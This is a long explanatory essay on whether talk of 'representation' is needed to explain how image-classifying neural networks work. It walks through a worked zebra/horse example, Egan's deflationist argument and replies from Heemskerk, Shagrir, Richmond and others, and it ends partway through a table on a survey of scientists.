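# Whether representational vocabulary is needed to explain how vision models classify images

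## How an image classifier works, and what it means to say that it represents something

An image classifier is a computer program that takes a picture and returns a label for it, such as "zebra" or "horse". Nearly all classifiers in use today are artificial neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic that turn the brightness of a picture's pixels into a score for each label. A training program, not a programmer, sets the constants in that arithmetic, which are called weights. It runs the network on a large collection of labelled pictures and repeatedly adjusts the weights to raise the score of the correct label. The usual version of ImageNet, a standard collection, holds about 1.3 million pictures in 1,000 categories.

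People who study these networks usually say that one part of a network detects curves, that another represents fur, or that the whole network sees a dog, rather than describing the arithmetic. Philosophers and machine-learning researchers disagree about what such words contribute. Some hold that a network's internal states really are about things in the picture, and that a complete explanation of its labels must mention what those states are about. Others hold that weights, training and the statistics of images already explain the labels, and that words like "represents" are only a manner of speaking. Working through one classification in full makes the disagreement easier to assess.

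### From pixels to a label

A computer stores a grey photograph as a grid of numbers, one per pixel, with higher numbers for brighter points. (A colour photograph has three such grids, for red, green and blue.) A convolutional network, the older of the two main designs, processes the grid with filters. A filter is a small grid of weights. The program lays it over one patch of the picture, multiplies each weight by the brightness under it, adds up the products and adds one further constant, the bias. Then it moves the filter along and repeats the sum. With X for the picture, V for the filter and u for the bias, the result at row i and column j is

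H(i, j) = u + Σ V(a, b) × X(i + a, j + b),

where the sum runs over all the offsets a and b that the filter covers. The computing element that outputs one such number is a unit, and the number is the unit's activation for that picture.

Reusing one small filter across the whole picture greatly reduces the number of weights. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, gives the example of a picture of a million pixels and a layer of a million units. The layer would need 10¹² weights if every pairing of pixel and unit had its own. Sharing one set of weights across all positions reduces that to 4 million, and also restricting each unit to nearby pixels reduces it to a few hundred. Reusing the filter assumes that a pattern counts the same wherever it appears in the picture.

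Suppose a patch is three pixels wide and three high, with brightness 1 down the left column and 9 down the right, and a filter has weights −1, 0 and +1 in each row and a bias of zero. Each row gives (−1 × 1) + (1 × 9) = 8, since the middle pixel's weight is zero, and the three rows add up to 24. If the bright column is on the left instead, the sum is −24. Most networks then apply a rectifier, the function max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0. So the unit's activation is 24 for the first patch and 0 for its mirror image. An evenly lit patch also gives 0, however bright it is.

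Later layers apply further filters to the grids of activations from earlier layers. In between, pooling layers shrink the grids, for example by keeping only the largest number in each small block. The last layer computes a weighted sum for each label, and a function called softmax turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to one: it raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. Suppose that a very small network has only two activations left at this point, the 24 from above and a 4 from a second unit. The weights for "zebra" are 0.1 and 0.2, and those for "horse" are 0.05 and 0.25. Then

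zebra: 0.1 × 24 + 0.2 × 4 = 3.2

horse: 0.05 × 24 + 0.25 × 4 = 2.2

and softmax gives about 0.73 for "zebra" and 0.27 for "horse". With the mirrored patch the first activation would be 0, the scores would be 0.8 and 1.0, and "horse" would win by about 0.55 to 0.45.

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced a newer design, the vision transformer, which cuts the picture into square patches instead of sliding filters across it. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels yields 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The program multiplies each patch by a learned matrix to get a vector, which is a list of 768 numbers in the smallest of the paper's three models, and adds a learned vector that depends on the patch's position. It puts one extra vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence. In the smallest model, the vectors then go through twelve layers, each with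 two steps. In the attention step, the program compares the vectors with one another, uses the comparisons to compute how much weight each position should give to every other, and passes each position a weighted average of information from all of them. (The name "attention" doesn't imply a mind.) In the second step, a small ordinary neural network, called an MLP, processes each vector separately.

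Neither step overwrites what was there. The program adds the output of each to the existing vector, and the running total goes by the name of the residual stream. *From Concepts to Components* (2025) writes it, for one position and for layer l, as

r(l) = r(l − 1) + Σ a(l, h) + m(l),

where a(l, h) is the contribution of attention head h, one of several attention computations that run side by side, and m(l) is the contribution of the MLP. At the end, the program computes the label scores from the class token alone. That token starts out identical for every picture, as *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space* (2023) points out, so whatever in it separates zebras from horses has to come in through attention.

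### The same run in three vocabularies

We can give an arithmetic and causal account of how the small network described earlier output "zebra". The right column was brighter than the left by 8 in all three rows, so the first activation was 24. Multiplying that activation by its two weights put the zebra score ahead. If the patch had been mirrored, the label would have been "horse". This account includes what-ifs as well as sums and causes, and it can be extended to a network of any size.

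Someone using a content-based vocabulary would say that the first unit represents a vertical edge, dark on the left and bright on the right, and that "zebra" scored highest because such edges are evidence of stripes. Someone using a mentalistic vocabulary would say that the network sees stripes and takes the animal for a zebra.

The content-based account adds a standard of correctness for the classifier's internal states. Suppose the photograph shows a plain grey horse standing half in the shade, and the edge of the shadow runs through the patch. Every number is the same as before, so the label is again "zebra". The arithmetic account can include the fact that a person would give a different label, but it provides no grounds for calling any intermediate number mistaken, since each was computed from the last in the usual way. The content-based account can locate the error. If the first unit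 represents the edge of a stripe, it misrepresented the edge of a shadow as the edge of a stripe. If it represents only an edge in brightness, it was right, and the error came later, when the final weights counted that edge towards "zebra". The numbers alone give no reason to prefer one of these descriptions over the other.

Mentalistic descriptions attribute more to a classifier than representational ones do. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recalls the distinction philosophers draw between a proposition and an attitude towards it. Believing that the house is on fire, for example, is very different from intending to set it on fire. "Sees stripes" and "thinks it is a zebra" assign both a content and an attitude, whereas "represents an edge" assigns only a content. So one can accept that a classifier has states with content and still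 deny that it sees or believes anything.

Causal descriptions can also cause confusion when they sound content-based. "The first unit responds to rises in brightness from left to right" mentions the picture and covers thousands of patches in a few words, but it is a causal generalisation and gives no sense in which the unit could be wrong. "Detects" often means no more than this. Someone who gave up representational vocabulary would therefore not have to list weights instead, so a fair test must compare that vocabulary with the best causal summary available.

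### Vehicle and content

Representation relates a vehicle, the state inside the system that does the representing, to a content, which is what that state is about. In the small network, the vehicle is the first unit's activation, and the content, if there is one, is an edge. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a philosopher's post on the forum LessWrong, recommends this distinction to people who study neural networks because they often use the word "feature" for both. The post's main example is a 2020 paper on circuits by Chris Olah and colleagues, which sometimes uses "feature" for parts of the network that weights connect and sometimes for things in the picture, such as a cat's eyes and whiskers.

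Separating content from vehicle gives two research questions. The first is which contents a model has states for, such as whether it represents dogs or just fluffy-looking things. The second is where the vehicles are. Researchers first looked for them in single units, but many now expect to find them in directions in activation space, which are particular combinations of many units' activations.

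*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to every layer of three vision transformers. These are small auxiliary networks that break an activation vector into a few components drawn from a large learned set. For about 6,600 components, people looked at the image patches that activated each one most strongly and wrote down what the patches had in common. The components are the candidate vehicles, and the annotations are the candidate contents. These contents range from colours and lines in early layers to parts of objects and whole objects in later ones. One component in the sixth layer, for example, is active on the foreheads of many different animals.

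The study describes one component in the first layer as a detector for L-shaped corners. It activates when a corner lines up with the patch grid, but not when the same corner is split between patches. How often the component makes mistakes depends on the annotation, even though the measurements are the same. It makes frequent mistakes if its content is "L-shaped corner", but hardly any if its content is "L-shaped corner lined up with the grid".

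### Two senses of "representation"

Part of the dispute arises because people use the word "representation" in two ways. Research on representation developed separately in machine learning, philosophy of science and neuroscience, as *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (2025) describes, and the word's meanings diverged.

In machine learning, the word "representation" is mostly operational. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, define a representation in this sense as an internal encoding of data that a model can use to perform some operation. They do not object to this usage, which is older than the current argument. A standard 2015 review by Yann LeCun and colleagues introduces deep learning as "representation-learning methods with multiple levels of representation". Some authors use the word more broadly, for any intermediate pattern of activations. In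 that sense, the pair of numbers 24 and 4 is the small network's representation of the photograph, and nobody doubts that classifiers have representations.

Philosophers usually require more than a correlation between an inner state and an external property before they say that the state represents the property. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding set out three conditions in 2023. The state must carry information about the property, the system must use that information in its task, and it must be possible for the state to misrepresent the property. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) and *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) both adopt these conditions, and the second paper gives a test for each. To test for information, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier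 that tries to read the property off the activations. To test for use, they remove the information from the activations and check whether performance drops. To test for misrepresentation, they copy in activations from a picture that has the property and check whether the output shifts as if the current picture had it too.

The first unit of the small network does well on these tests for the property "brightness rises from left to right". Its activation tracks the property, and the final scores depend on that activation. If an experimenter sets the activation to 24 while an evenly lit patch is in front of the filter, the zebra score rises as it would if an edge were there. The condition of use is the one that requires experiments. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024) gives the example of a person deciding whether to eat an apple. On its account, a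 brain state represents ripeness only if the decision gets its information about ripeness from that state. Experimenters can establish this by altering the state and observing what changes downstream.

*What does it mean to represent?* (2022) denies that an ordinary classifier can satisfy the third condition. Its example is a network that labels a young face with painted-on wrinkles as "old". The network is sensitive to wrinkle patterns, and the input contained one, so from the network's own perspective there was no mistake. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's test does not settle this. It shows that an activation transplanted into the wrong surroundings still has its normal effects, but a sceptic can answer that this is interference by the experimenter rather than an error by the network. Answering the sceptic requires a theory of what fixes a state's content, and Landau and Keren complain that researchers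 often move from the operational sense of representation to the philosophical one without offering such a theory.

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) makes a related complaint. Its author, who suspected that neural nets just estimate conditional densities (the probability of each label given the pixels), reviewed the machine-learning literature and found researchers too vague about "representing a concept" to offer testable hypotheses. The complaint about vagueness is fair, but the suspicion seems weaker, because a description of what a network estimates leaves open how it does the estimating. A network that outputs the probability of "zebra" might or might not do so through states that meet Harding's conditions.

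### What "needed" can mean

"We need representational vocabulary to explain what classifiers do" can be any of three claims.

- Convenience: the vocabulary makes explanations shorter and easier to follow.
- Practical need: researchers could not in practice find, state or use the explanations without it, given the size of the networks and the limits of human memory.
- Explanatory need: an explanation that leaves it out leaves something about the network's behaviour unexplained, even for a reader with unlimited time and memory.

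Hardly anyone disputes that representational vocabulary is convenient. Whether people need it in practice depends partly on them and their tools, and that need could disappear if somebody found a causal vocabulary that worked as well. Philosophers disagree mainly about whether explanations need it. Frances Egan, for example, accepts that talk of content is useful but denies that it is part of the explanation.

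People often present evidence for one of these claims as evidence for another. Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe that researchers still do not understand a network, although they know its every weight, can compute its output for any input and can intervene on it at any point with complete precision. In a companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), they consider the "straightforward explanation" of a network, which lists its computations in order. They count it as valid, causal and falsifiable, but fault it for being neither concise nor illuminating. That is a good reason to want a shorter explanation, but it does not show that the straightforward one leaves out any fact about the network, or that a shorter one has to mention content.

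They also borrow a scheme from the vision scientist David Marr, who distinguished the goal of a computation, the algorithm that achieves it, and the physical implementation. On this view, researchers don't know the algorithm. But "subtract the left column from the right, discard negative results, weight and add" is an algorithm, and it has no contents beyond pixel values. Marr's definition of the algorithm level, however, includes the representation of the input and output, so it is disputed whether an algorithm can be specified without contents.

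### What there is to explain

The answer may also depend on what the explanation is for. Geiger and colleagues think that a causal account of the sort they develop is about as much as one can ask for when explaining one fixed mapping from inputs to outputs, in one artefact at one time. The single label "zebra" in the example above is such a case, because little is left to ask about it once we know the sums that produced it and what would have happened with a mirrored patch.

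A pattern of errors is a harder case. Suppose that larger networks of the same kind also classify striped sofas, barred windows and horses in dappled shade as zebras. One possible explanation is that they represent all these things as striped animals. Geiger and colleagues examine a similar case, a network that judges whether two things are the same. The network almost follows a simple algorithm, but one unequal pair puts it into the state that equal pairs normally produce, and it gives the wrong answer. They find it natural to say that the network misrepresents the pair as equal, and that this helps to explain the answer. But they point out that a slightly more complicated algorithm that includes this exception fits the network perfectly, and by that algorithm the network did what it always does. So misrepresentation explains the answer only if there is some reason to prefer the simpler,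 less accurate description. They suggest two possible reasons: the surrounding system may treat the answer as an error and tend to correct it, or simple descriptions may predict better in general.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think the thing to explain is a classifier's success on new pictures. A network trained on randomly assigned labels can memorise them, but this doesn't help it classify new pictures, whereas a network trained on real labels learns regularities that also hold in new pictures. Geiger and colleagues illustrate the point with a child who can tell whether two shapes match and whether two facial expressions match. If she has a general procedure for judging sameness, she should also be able to judge whether arrows pointing up or down match, provided she can tell those apart. If she fails, the hypothesis about what she represents was wrong, or at least too broad. Content-based descriptions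 are useful here because they imply predictions about untested cases, but an equally general causal summary would imply the same predictions.

How the ability arose is a separate question about the history of the weights. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives a small example. It first builds an edge filter by hand from two weights, 1 and −1, and runs it over a picture of a black band on a white background. The output is 1 at one border of the band, −1 at the other and 0 everywhere else. It then starts a new filter with random weights and adjusts them step by step to reduce the squared difference between the new filter's output and the original's. The training procedure uses pairs of inputs and outputs and contains no instruction to find edges.

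## Egan's argument that content does no explanatory work, and the replies

Deflationism about content is the view that scientists are right to attribute content to a state when doing so is useful, but that these attributions don't describe a special relation between the state and the world. Its main defender is the philosopher Frances Egan, whose book *Deflating Mental Representation* came out in 2025. Egan writes about theories of how people and animals see, reach and navigate, rather than about image classifiers. Most of her argument also applies to classifiers because they compute mathematical functions, as the brain does in those theories.

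### The argument step by step

Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, a reply to Egan, reconstructs the argument roughly as follows.

1. Content explains an ability only if it belongs to the "theory proper", the part of a scientific theory that suffices to explain that ability.
2. Content belongs to the theory proper only if it is both essential and naturalistic. It is essential if scientists sort states into kinds partly by their content. It is naturalistic if some privileged relation in nature, such as a causal one, fixes what a state is about.
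3. Scientists sort states by the mathematical functions they compute, not by content.
4. Scientists' practical interests help to determine which content they attribute, so no natural relation fixes it.
5. Therefore content is not part of the theory proper and does not explain.

Step 2 makes both conditions necessary, so content is not part of the explanation unless it meets both. A critic who accepts step 2 therefore has to rebut both step 3 and step 4.

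Egan's *How to think about mental content* (2013) supports step 3 with an example from David Marr's theory of early vision, a filter that takes in the intensity of light at points in the retinal image and computes how it changes across the image. For Marr, the description that matters is the mathematical one, that the filter computes the Laplacian of a Gaussian. The Gaussian part blurs the image slightly by averaging neighbouring points, and the Laplacian part measures how the slope of the brightness changes. In one dimension and without the blur, the filter adds the brightness of a pixel's two neighbours and subtracts twice the pixel's own. For a row of pixels with brightness 1, 1, 1, 9, 9, 9, the four inner pixels give 0, 8, −8 and 0. The change of sign between 8 and −8, called a zero-crossing, marks where the brightness jumps.

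Egan argues that the same device would compute the same function in an auditory system, or in a world where light behaved differently. Its states would be about something else, or about nothing, yet a theorist would still classify it as the same computing device. Orlandi (2026), reviewing the book in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, objects that this begs the question. An aneroid barometer can serve as an altimeter or a tyre gauge, and it is an open question whether its states are of the same kind in both uses. The example doesn't clearly favour either side. The spring and needle work the same way in both instruments, as Egan would expect, but explaining why pilots can rely on the reading also requires the fact that air pressure falls with height.

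The standard example for step 4 is a frog that snaps at flies. Philosophers disagree about whether the internal state that causes the snap represents a fly, frog food, or a small dark moving thing. In the frog's normal surroundings, the state covaries with all three because they occur together. Egan, in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, thinks the choice among them depends on what a scientist wants to explain. Someone studying the frog's place in its environment will probably say "fly", while someone studying how its visual mechanisms work may prefer "small dark moving thing". The scientist's interests are not part of any natural relation between the frog and the fly.

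Egan accepts that nobody could justify reading a system's states as Dow Jones share prices unless the states tracked the market. Orlandi replies that if the mechanism and its environment rule out most candidates, our inability to say exactly what a toad's neurons represent doesn't show that they represent nothing. Both philosophers agree that natural facts limit which contents can be assigned to a state, but they disagree about whether the remaining vagueness is ordinary imprecision in a real content or a gap that scientists fill by choosing a content.

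### What Egan keeps in the theory

The theory proper still specifies the mathematical function that a mechanism computes, the algorithm, the structures on which the algorithm operates, and eventually the neural matter that carries it out. It also includes what Egan calls an ecological component, which covers facts about the normal environment, especially which internal states reliably occur with which external things. These facts explain why computing that function is enough for success in that environment. For example, Marr's filter helps an animal find the borders of objects because, in ordinary light, brightness often changes sharply there.

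Egan also allows for "mathematical content". The filter's inputs represent intensities and its outputs represent rates of change, in the sense that a theorist can map the physical states onto those numbers. The book compares this to measurement, where a stone may have a mass of seven grams without standing in any meaningful relation to the number seven. Orlandi doubts that such a mapping should be called content. Even so, it offers an answer to the worry that nobody can specify an algorithm without saying what its inputs and outputs represent. On Egan's view, a theorist has to say which numbers the inputs and outputs map onto, but not whether they represent things in the world such as edges or flies.

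Egan instead assigns talk of edges and flies to a "gloss", an informal characterisation accompanying the theory. *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation* describes the gloss as "connective tissue" between the causal processes in the theory and the abilities that people describe as seeing or knowing. A gloss lets people classify a mechanism's runs as accurate, when the normal kind of stimulus caused the state, or mistaken, when something else did. It also helps them keep track of changes in a complicated system. It can stand in for a mechanism that nobody has yet described, as when a vision scientist names an unknown structure EDGE and then looks for it.

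The small network that labels photographs as zebras or horses fits this scheme easily. Its function is the arithmetic that leads from the patch to the scores. The ecological component would be the fact, if it is one, that a rise in brightness from left to right was more common in training photographs of zebras than of horses. The same facts explain why the network got the shaded grey horse wrong. The usual link between such a rise and zebras did not hold in that photograph.

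For Egan, choosing between "stripe" and "edge in brightness" as the content of the first unit is like choosing between "fly" and "small dark moving thing". The choice doesn't change the explanation of the label, but an engineer has a reason to mention stripes when explaining why the network usually succeeds with zebras, and brightness when explaining how the filter works.

### Heemskerk's reply from the study of face cells

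Heemskerk accepts steps 1 and 2 and tries to defeat steps 3 and 4 with a single case, Le Chang and Doris Tsao's 2017 study *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*. Chang and Tsao took 200 photographs of faces and marked landmarks by hand, such as points on the eyes, nose and mouth. They then applied principal components analysis, which finds the combinations of measurements that vary most, and kept 25 "shape" dimensions. The first combined the hairline, the width of the face and the height of the eyes. Another 25 dimensions described "appearance", the texture and tone that remain after a program moves the landmarks to their average positions. Software generated new faces from random values on all 50 dimensions, and the researchers recorded how single cells in the brains of macaque monkeys responded.

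A simple formula fits the responses. *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex*, a later study, gives it as

r = c · f + c₀,

where r is the cell's response, f is the list of numbers that describes the face, c is the cell's own list of weights, or its axis, and c₀ is a constant. The dot product multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, just as a filter does with pixels. Chang and Tsao found each axis from the cell's spike-triggered average, which is the average of the faces shown, weighted by how much the cell fired at each. On average a cell encoded 6.1 of the 50 dimensions. In the middle face areas most cells had axes that consisted mainly of shape dimensions, and in the anterior medial area most had axes that consisted mainly of appearance dimensions. Both areas contained some cells of each kind.

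Because the responses are weighted sums, researchers can work backwards from them to the face. If faces varied on only two dimensions, w and e, one cell's response, measured from its baseline, might be 2w − e, and another's might be w + e. If the responses are −1 and 4, adding the two equations gives 3w = 3, so w is 1 and e is 3. *Representation of multiple objects in macaque category-selective areas* describes the same procedure for whole populations of cells, with a matrix in place of the two equations. Chang and Tsao reported that 200 cells were enough to decode any human face.

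Heemskerk objects to step 3 on the grounds that both kinds of cell compute the same function, a dot product. Chang and Tsao wrote that the cells differ in the axes they encode, not in the coding scheme. Location doesn't separate them either, since each area contains both kinds. So the scientists must have sorted them by content, into cells for shape and cells for appearance. One could answer that dot products with different weights are different functions. Heemskerk replies that no mathematical principle determines the weights in a cell's axis. Each weight is a measure of how the cell responds to a particular feature of faces, and without that link the weights wouldn't explain face recognition.

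Egan also holds that a property is essential only if changing it changes the system itself. Heemskerk takes this to mean a change in what the system achieves or how it achieves it. He imagines that all faces become flat like a mannequin's while each gives off its own sound, and that the shape cells somehow come to encode the sounds and later areas can use this information. The change in content would then have changed the system, because the monkey would either no longer recognise faces or recognise them by a different procedure.

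Against step 4, Heemskerk argues that encoding and decoding narrow content down without appeal to anyone's interests. Heemskerk uses the example of "grue", which applies to things seen before 2040 if they are green and to things seen later if they are blue. A visual system without a clock cannot encode grue, so none of its states represents it. Decoding limits content further. Suppose that a neuron fires 50 times a second for green and 100 times for blue, but every later neuron treats any rate above 50 as 50. An experimenter who recorded the first neuron and knew the date could detect grue, but the rest of the brain could not. The first neuron's content can therefore include only differences that the later neurons can pick up.

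The empirical support for the decoding half is incomplete, as Heemskerk acknowledges. Chang and Tsao mainly showed what researchers can decode from the cells, and only hypothesised that the rest of the brain decodes them too. Rossion and Taubert (2017), in a commentary on *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, also reject the claim that the study cracked the code for recognising individual faces. More recently, *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* reported that the axes of face cells switch about 100 milliseconds after a face appears. If a cell's axis determines its content, the content changes within a single glance. That study described its pictures by their activations in AlexNet, an image classifier, instead of by facial landmarks, so researchers can evidently compare axes without the vocabulary of shape and appearance.

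### Whether the reply carries over to a classifier

*Convolutional neural networks explain tuning properties* repeated the shape-and-appearance test on the units of trained networks. For each unit, the researchers computed an average face weighted by the unit's activations, and then the index (S − A)/(S + A), where S and A are the lengths of that average's shape and appearance parts. The index runs from −1 for pure appearance to +1 for pure shape. The networks reproduced the tuning of the anterior face areas but not that of the middle ones. So people can sort a classifier's units the way Chang and Tsao sorted cells.

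Explanations of image classifiers may not need content to distinguish one unit from another. If the zebra network had a second filter that mirrored the first, with weights +1, 0 and −1 in each row, both units would compute a weighted sum. Heemskerk's argument suggests that only content would distinguish them, because one would represent edges that brighten to the right and the other edges that brighten to the left. But an engineer could distinguish them by their weights, which are set by training and stored in a file that anyone can read. In the monkey, experimenters could discover the weights only by showing faces and measuring responses. Weights also matter in Egan's own example. Marr's filter performs a convolution, as does every filter in a convolutional network, and it counts as a Laplacian of a Gaussian only because of its particular weights.

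Units in late layers are a better case for Heemskerk, because their weights apply to earlier activations and are hard for a person to interpret. To find out that such a unit responds mainly to shape, researchers have to show it faces with known features. But this tells them which changes in a face alter the activation, and Egan's theory proper can include that information. Heemskerk objects that the ecological component is too loose, because faces covary with hands and hands play no part in recognising faces. But an experimenter can rule out hands with a causal test, by changing them and seeing that the activation stays the same. The thought experiment about sounds has a similar weakness. When the cells switch from shape to sound, the weights or the covariations change too, so a theory without content would already describe the difference.

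Heemskerk's answer to step 4 is stronger, because a classifier's later weights are known exactly and nobody has to guess what the later layers can decode. The first unit of the zebra network outputs 0 both for an evenly lit patch and for one that is brighter on the left, so its content cannot include the difference between them. The later layers also cannot use this unit to distinguish the edge of a stripe from the edge of a shadow, because both give 24. By Heemskerk's standard, then, the unit represents a rise in brightness, whatever the engineer's interests. This makes its content more determinate, but it also means that the unit represented the shaded horse correctly, and it is hard to think of any photograph it would misrepresent.

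Heemskerk also restricts the kinds of content that can explain. Scientists should have a hypothesis about what the system itself decodes, should define the content in technical terms, and should be explaining an ability that involves things outside the system. "Shape" meets these conditions because Chang and Tsao defined it exactly, but "face" does not, and Heemskerk counts the statement that these cells represent faces as a gloss. By the same standard, "this unit represents fur" is a gloss until somebody defines fur precisely enough to vary it in an experiment. Much of what researchers say about classifiers would therefore be a gloss, as Egan argues, even if Heemskerk is right.

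### Objections to the line between theory and gloss

When Egan summarised the book for a symposium on the Brains Blog, a reader named Wolfgang objected that the ability the theory is meant to explain already involves content. He argued that scientists start from an animal that catches prey or a person who sees an edge, rather than from neutral causes that they interpret at the end, and that they need that description to decide which correlations matter. Egan agreed that scientists describe the ability in such terms, but denied that the explanation must use them too. Wolfgang replied that if explanatory relevance depends partly on interests, as Egan accepts, then interests also shape the choice of mechanism, and it is hard to separate the theory from the gloss.

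Egan's answer about success seems right for a classifier. "It recognises zebras" describes the explanatory target in terms of zebras, but the underlying fact is that the network's labels usually match the labels people give. A causal account can explain this match without attributing content to anything inside the network. People's labels do have meanings, but this shows only that content enters the description of the task. The objection about relevance is harder to dismiss, because our interests determine whether we explain this match or the heat the processor gives off. That objection applies to Egan's mechanisms as much as to content.

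Egan holds that vehicles are structures really present in the brain. Mace and Roskies reply, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, that nobody finds these structures without first attributing content. Experimenters look for a signal that correlates with something, such as a feature of the stimulus, and provisionally treat the signal as representing it. They then revise their account of the signal, the content and the computation together, and may decide that the vehicle is the timing of spikes or the activity of a population rather than the firing rate of one cell. Mace and Roskies argue that if content plays so large a part in finding the vehicles, putting it outside the theory is only a verbal manoeuvre.

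Egan answers in *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies* that a stimulus feature is not yet a content. The causal relation between the feature and the neural activity is part of the theory and helps determine which content people will attribute. A provisional attribution can guide the search and still be absent from the finished account. Mace and Roskies allow that a finished account in purely causal language may be possible, so they show most clearly that scientists need content to develop one.

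Researchers know a classifier's units and weights from the start, but not which groupings matter. If the vehicles are directions in activation space, someone has to find them. Sparse autoencoders find candidates without using labels, and people annotate the results afterwards. This order doesn't fit Mace and Roskies's description, at least during extraction. Researchers who begin with a concept such as "striped" and search the activations for it fit it much better.

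### Which function does the system compute?

In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Shagrir attacks the part of Egan's theory that was supposed not to depend on content. Suppose an electrical gate's output voltage is low when both inputs are low, and high otherwise. The gate computes OR if high voltage stands for "true", because one true input is enough to make the output true, but it computes AND if low voltage stands for "true", because both inputs must then be true.

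The same gate can connect two pressure sensors to a robot arm in two ways. In one set-up, high voltages signal pressure and the arm moves when either sensor is pressed, so OR explains the movement. In the other, low voltages signal pressure and the arm moves only when both sensors are pressed, so AND explains it. Shagrir attributes the difference to what the voltages represent. If he is right, the function the gate computes depends on content. Harbecke and Shagrir build on such cases in *From Computational Indeterminacy to the Causal Relevance of Mental Content* to argue that content is causally relevant.

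In *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, Egan says that causal facts about voltages are enough. Once someone has specified which voltages arrive under which conditions and how the gate responds, semantic facts have nothing left to settle. These causal facts do explain the arm's movements. It is less obvious that they single out OR or AND, since the complete list of voltages is compatible with both names. Egan could reply that the names add nothing to the list, but then the mathematical function would look more like a gloss, as Shagrir predicts.

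A classifier's output has an uncontroversial version of the same feature. A separate list pairs each output position with a word. If "zebra" and "horse" are swapped on the list, every sum in the network stays the same, but the program prints "horse" where it used to print "zebra", and vice versa. Whether the network classifies an image correctly therefore depends on facts outside the arithmetic, including what people mean by "zebra". This gives content a place in describing the whole program's task, but it doesn't give content to the first unit, whose activation is 24 under either list.

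Michael Kirchhoff objects in *Author's Reply to Frances Egan* that the visual system does not literally compute the Laplacian of a Gaussian, because the mathematics assumes a continuous, noise-free image and an infinite domain. Egan asks in return whether a pocket calculator literally adds. Kirchhoff's objection concerns biological vision. It has less force against the first layer of a classifier, where the filter covers nine pixels and the program carries out the nine multiplications that the mathematics specifies, apart from rounding.

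Even if Egan is right about explanations, it doesn't follow that nothing has content. Chirimuuta, in *A "Left Sellarsian" Response to a "Right Sellarsian" Proposal*, observes that science deals only with causal relations from the outset, so the absence of content from its explanations doesn't tell us what exists. Egan, in *Author's Reply to Mazviita Chirimuuta*, says that deflationism accommodates both the scientific and the everyday picture. A causal theory of vision doesn't undermine a person's claim that she sees a zebra. By the same reasoning, a complete causal account of a classifier would show that this kind of explanation doesn't need content, but would leave open whether the classifier's states have any.

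### Richmond's alternative

Richmond, in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, asks what scientists do with the notion of representation rather than what representation is. Richmond proposes that they use it to project the structure of one domain onto another. An engineer building a computer thinks of voltages as 1s and 0s, and can then arrange the circuits so that their causes and effects mirror the rules of logic. Someone who found an unfamiliar computer on a beach would use the same idea in reverse, trying out mathematical functions as models of what the circuits do.

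The Antikythera mechanism comes close to being a real example. It is an ancient Greek device that used gears to calculate astronomical relationships. One part is a pin that moves in a slot. Researchers describe it in terms of the lunar inequality, the uneven pace at which the moon appears to cross the sky, and they debate which function fits the part by debating which astronomical relationship it represents. They are using the sky as a model of the gears, which helps them understand the machine whether or not the pin represents the moon in some stricter philosophical sense. Richmond thinks neuroscientists do the same when they use relations in the environment to model the causes inside a brain.

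This account handles errors by treating the model as an idealisation. People sometimes see a face in an electrical socket, so a model in which the brain simply follows the relation between features and faces will not be perfectly accurate. Calling such cases misrepresentations marks them as departures from the causal pattern the model is mainly meant to capture. Scientists may ignore a departure caused by tiredness or boredom, but study one that reveals something about the mechanism. This offers a practical answer to Geiger and colleagues' question about their network for judging sameness, which was why anyone should prefer a simple algorithm with an error to a complicated one that fits every case.

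On this account, someone who says that the zebra network's first unit represents stripe edges is trying out a model in which the network's steps parallel the relations between edges, stripes and zebras. The shaded horse is then an exception to set aside, or a reason to try "brightness edges" instead. Richmond expects the strategy to work best for complex systems whose abilities concern things outside them, and which evolution or design has fitted to a structured environment. Large trained classifiers meet that description, but their inner steps may still not mirror anything in the world.

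Richmond sympathises with Egan but thinks that deflationists invite a dilemma whenever they say what representation is. If having content is trivial, critics accuse them of eliminating it, and if it is substantial, ordinary realists can accept their account. Asking only what the notion does for scientists avoids the dilemma. It also makes representational talk part of building models rather than an addition to a finished theory. This is a good argument that researchers need the vocabulary in practice, but a weaker one that explanations need it. Using representational talk to build a causal model succeeds only if the model is accurate, and one could state that model without saying how it was found.

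### How brain scientists use the word

Realists often appeal to scientific practice, so it matters what scientists mean by "represents". Favela and Machery (2023) studied this with a survey experiment in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*. They sent 14,338 invitations, though university servers blocked many of them, and also advertised on blogs and mailing lists. In all, 736 people completed the survey, and the analysis covered neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers.

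Participants read four short accounts of experiments in which a brain responded to pictures, such as faces. They then rated six descriptions of the brain activity on a seven-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". Three descriptions imply that the activity stands for something: it represents the stimulus, is about it, or identifies it. Two are causal: the activity responds to the stimulus or processes it. The sixth is that the activity carries information about the stimulus. Each account tested a different factor.

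| What the account tested | Effect on willingness to say "represents" |
|---|---|
| A single neuron or a whole brain area | Very little difference |
| A response to faces only, or to houses as well | Psychologists agreed more when the response was to faces only; no clear effect for neuroscientists |
| The response alone, or as part of a wider network that uses it | No effect found |
| A face area that once responded to a house | Neuroscientists and psychologists were unwilling to call this a misrepresentation; philosophers were less unwilling |

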